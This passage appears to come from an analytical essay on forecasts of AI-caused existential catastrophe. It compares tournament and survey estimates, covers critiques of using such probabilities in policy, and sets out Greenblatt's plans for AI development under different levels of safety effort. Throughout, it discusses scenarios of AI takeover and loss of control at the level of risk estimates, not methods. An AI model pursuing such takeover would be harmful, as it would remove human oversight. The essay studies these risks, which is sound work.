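The best-known forecasting exercise on existential risk contains little about world orders. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe this tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In four stages, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were rewarded for accuracy and for persuading one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The tournament ended shortly before the release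 of ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what forecasters would say now.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found an even wider gap in a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

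These headline figures average over every world order, but a very low average still limits the risk a forecaster can consistently assign to each one. A sceptic who puts the overall risk at 0.12% and the chance of a singleton by 2100 at 5% cannot put the risk under a singleton above 2.4%, because 5% of 2.4% is already the full 0.12%.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives conditional probabilities in the opposite direction. It asked 135 researchers, 75 of whom responded, to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each scenario was responsible. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each of five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", though individual answers varied greatly. Like the 2023 model's figure for catastrophes with one dominant AI, these answers don't show which kind of world is safer.

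Forecasting websites need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they often have to ask about something narrower. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined this by performance in graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, which matters much less than general intelligence, though it is much easier to check.

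A question about a singleton would have the same difficulty, because nobody can tell whether a government could defeat every threat to its supremacy until a threat appears. A website could instead ask whether a single authority will license every large AI data centre by 2040. That question would be easy to settle, but the authority might have no power over armies, taxes or borders.

Few published estimates are conditional on a true singleton. Greenblatt's Plan B comes closest to one dominant power, but a country with a lead of one to three years still has rivals and could soon lose its advantage. Kokotajlo's 15% assumes a deal between two powers that remain independent. Wildeford estimates how likely an AI singleton is to form, and the AI Futures Project estimates how likely a chief executive is to become dictator, but neither figure is the risk of catastrophe under a singleton. Any estimate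 of that risk under a human-controlled world government has to come from a model with assumed inputs or from guesswork.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none works for existential risk from AI.

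Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as insurers do with drivers' records, but no past case closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing about it from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, which some people have used for comparison.

A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on future inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory.

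That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. Few participants changed their minds, even though they spent months on the questions and could earn money by persuading others.

A good track record would not show whose estimates of very rare events to trust, because ordinary forecasts hardly test that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk, but such risks make up so few of her forecasts that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that she was worse under one common scoring method, and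 around a trillion under another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, and should choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

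Their case against precise figures is convincing, but it less clearly supports their advice, because they also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader pointed out that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either. The claim is also a comparison between a world with the restrictions and a world without them, so it needs the same kind of judgement as a comparison between Greenblatt's Plans A and D.

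Another reader objected that a government can't use an overall estimate to judge how much difference a policy would make. For an asteroid, it can compare trying to deflect it with doing nothing. AI has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing, because companies make their systems more reliable and controllable anyway in order to sell them. An overall estimate includes some unstated amount of this work. Conditional estimates partly solve this problem. Greenblatt's five levels describe how much effort each figure assumes, though the difference between two conditional probabilities may still not equal the effect of a policy.

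Comparing estimates can be useful even when the estimates themselves are wrong. Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan D is more than six times his estimate under Plan A. If all his estimates were ten times too high, that ratio would be unchanged, but the absolute benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A would be only a tenth as large as they imply.

Errors do not always affect both sides of a comparison equally. Nate Soares of MIRI, in one of the reactions to Plan A that Mowshowitz collects, doubts that the plan would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks its best chance is producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. On that view, the risk stays high under both plans unless Plan A turns into Plan S. The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that superintelligence would bring nearly unlimited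 power, so he would presumably consider the risk of takeover low under both.

The large gap in Greenblatt's table therefore depends on the belief that alignment is too hard for a hurried developer to solve but could be solved in about ten years. People who share this belief can learn something from his comparison even if they distrust his percentages, but it should not persuade people who don't share the belief.

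The probabilities of the plans are easier to forecast than the risks under them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have been invaluable in predicting geopolitical events, and there are many past treaties, withdrawals and failed negotiations to learn from. A forecaster with a good record on such questions could estimate the chance of a verified US–China deal by 2030, and the outcome could later be checked. If that chance were 15% instead of 5%, and the extra 10 points came from Plan D's probability, Greenblatt's risk estimates would imply a total risk 3.8 percentage points lower, even without any new knowledge about alignment.
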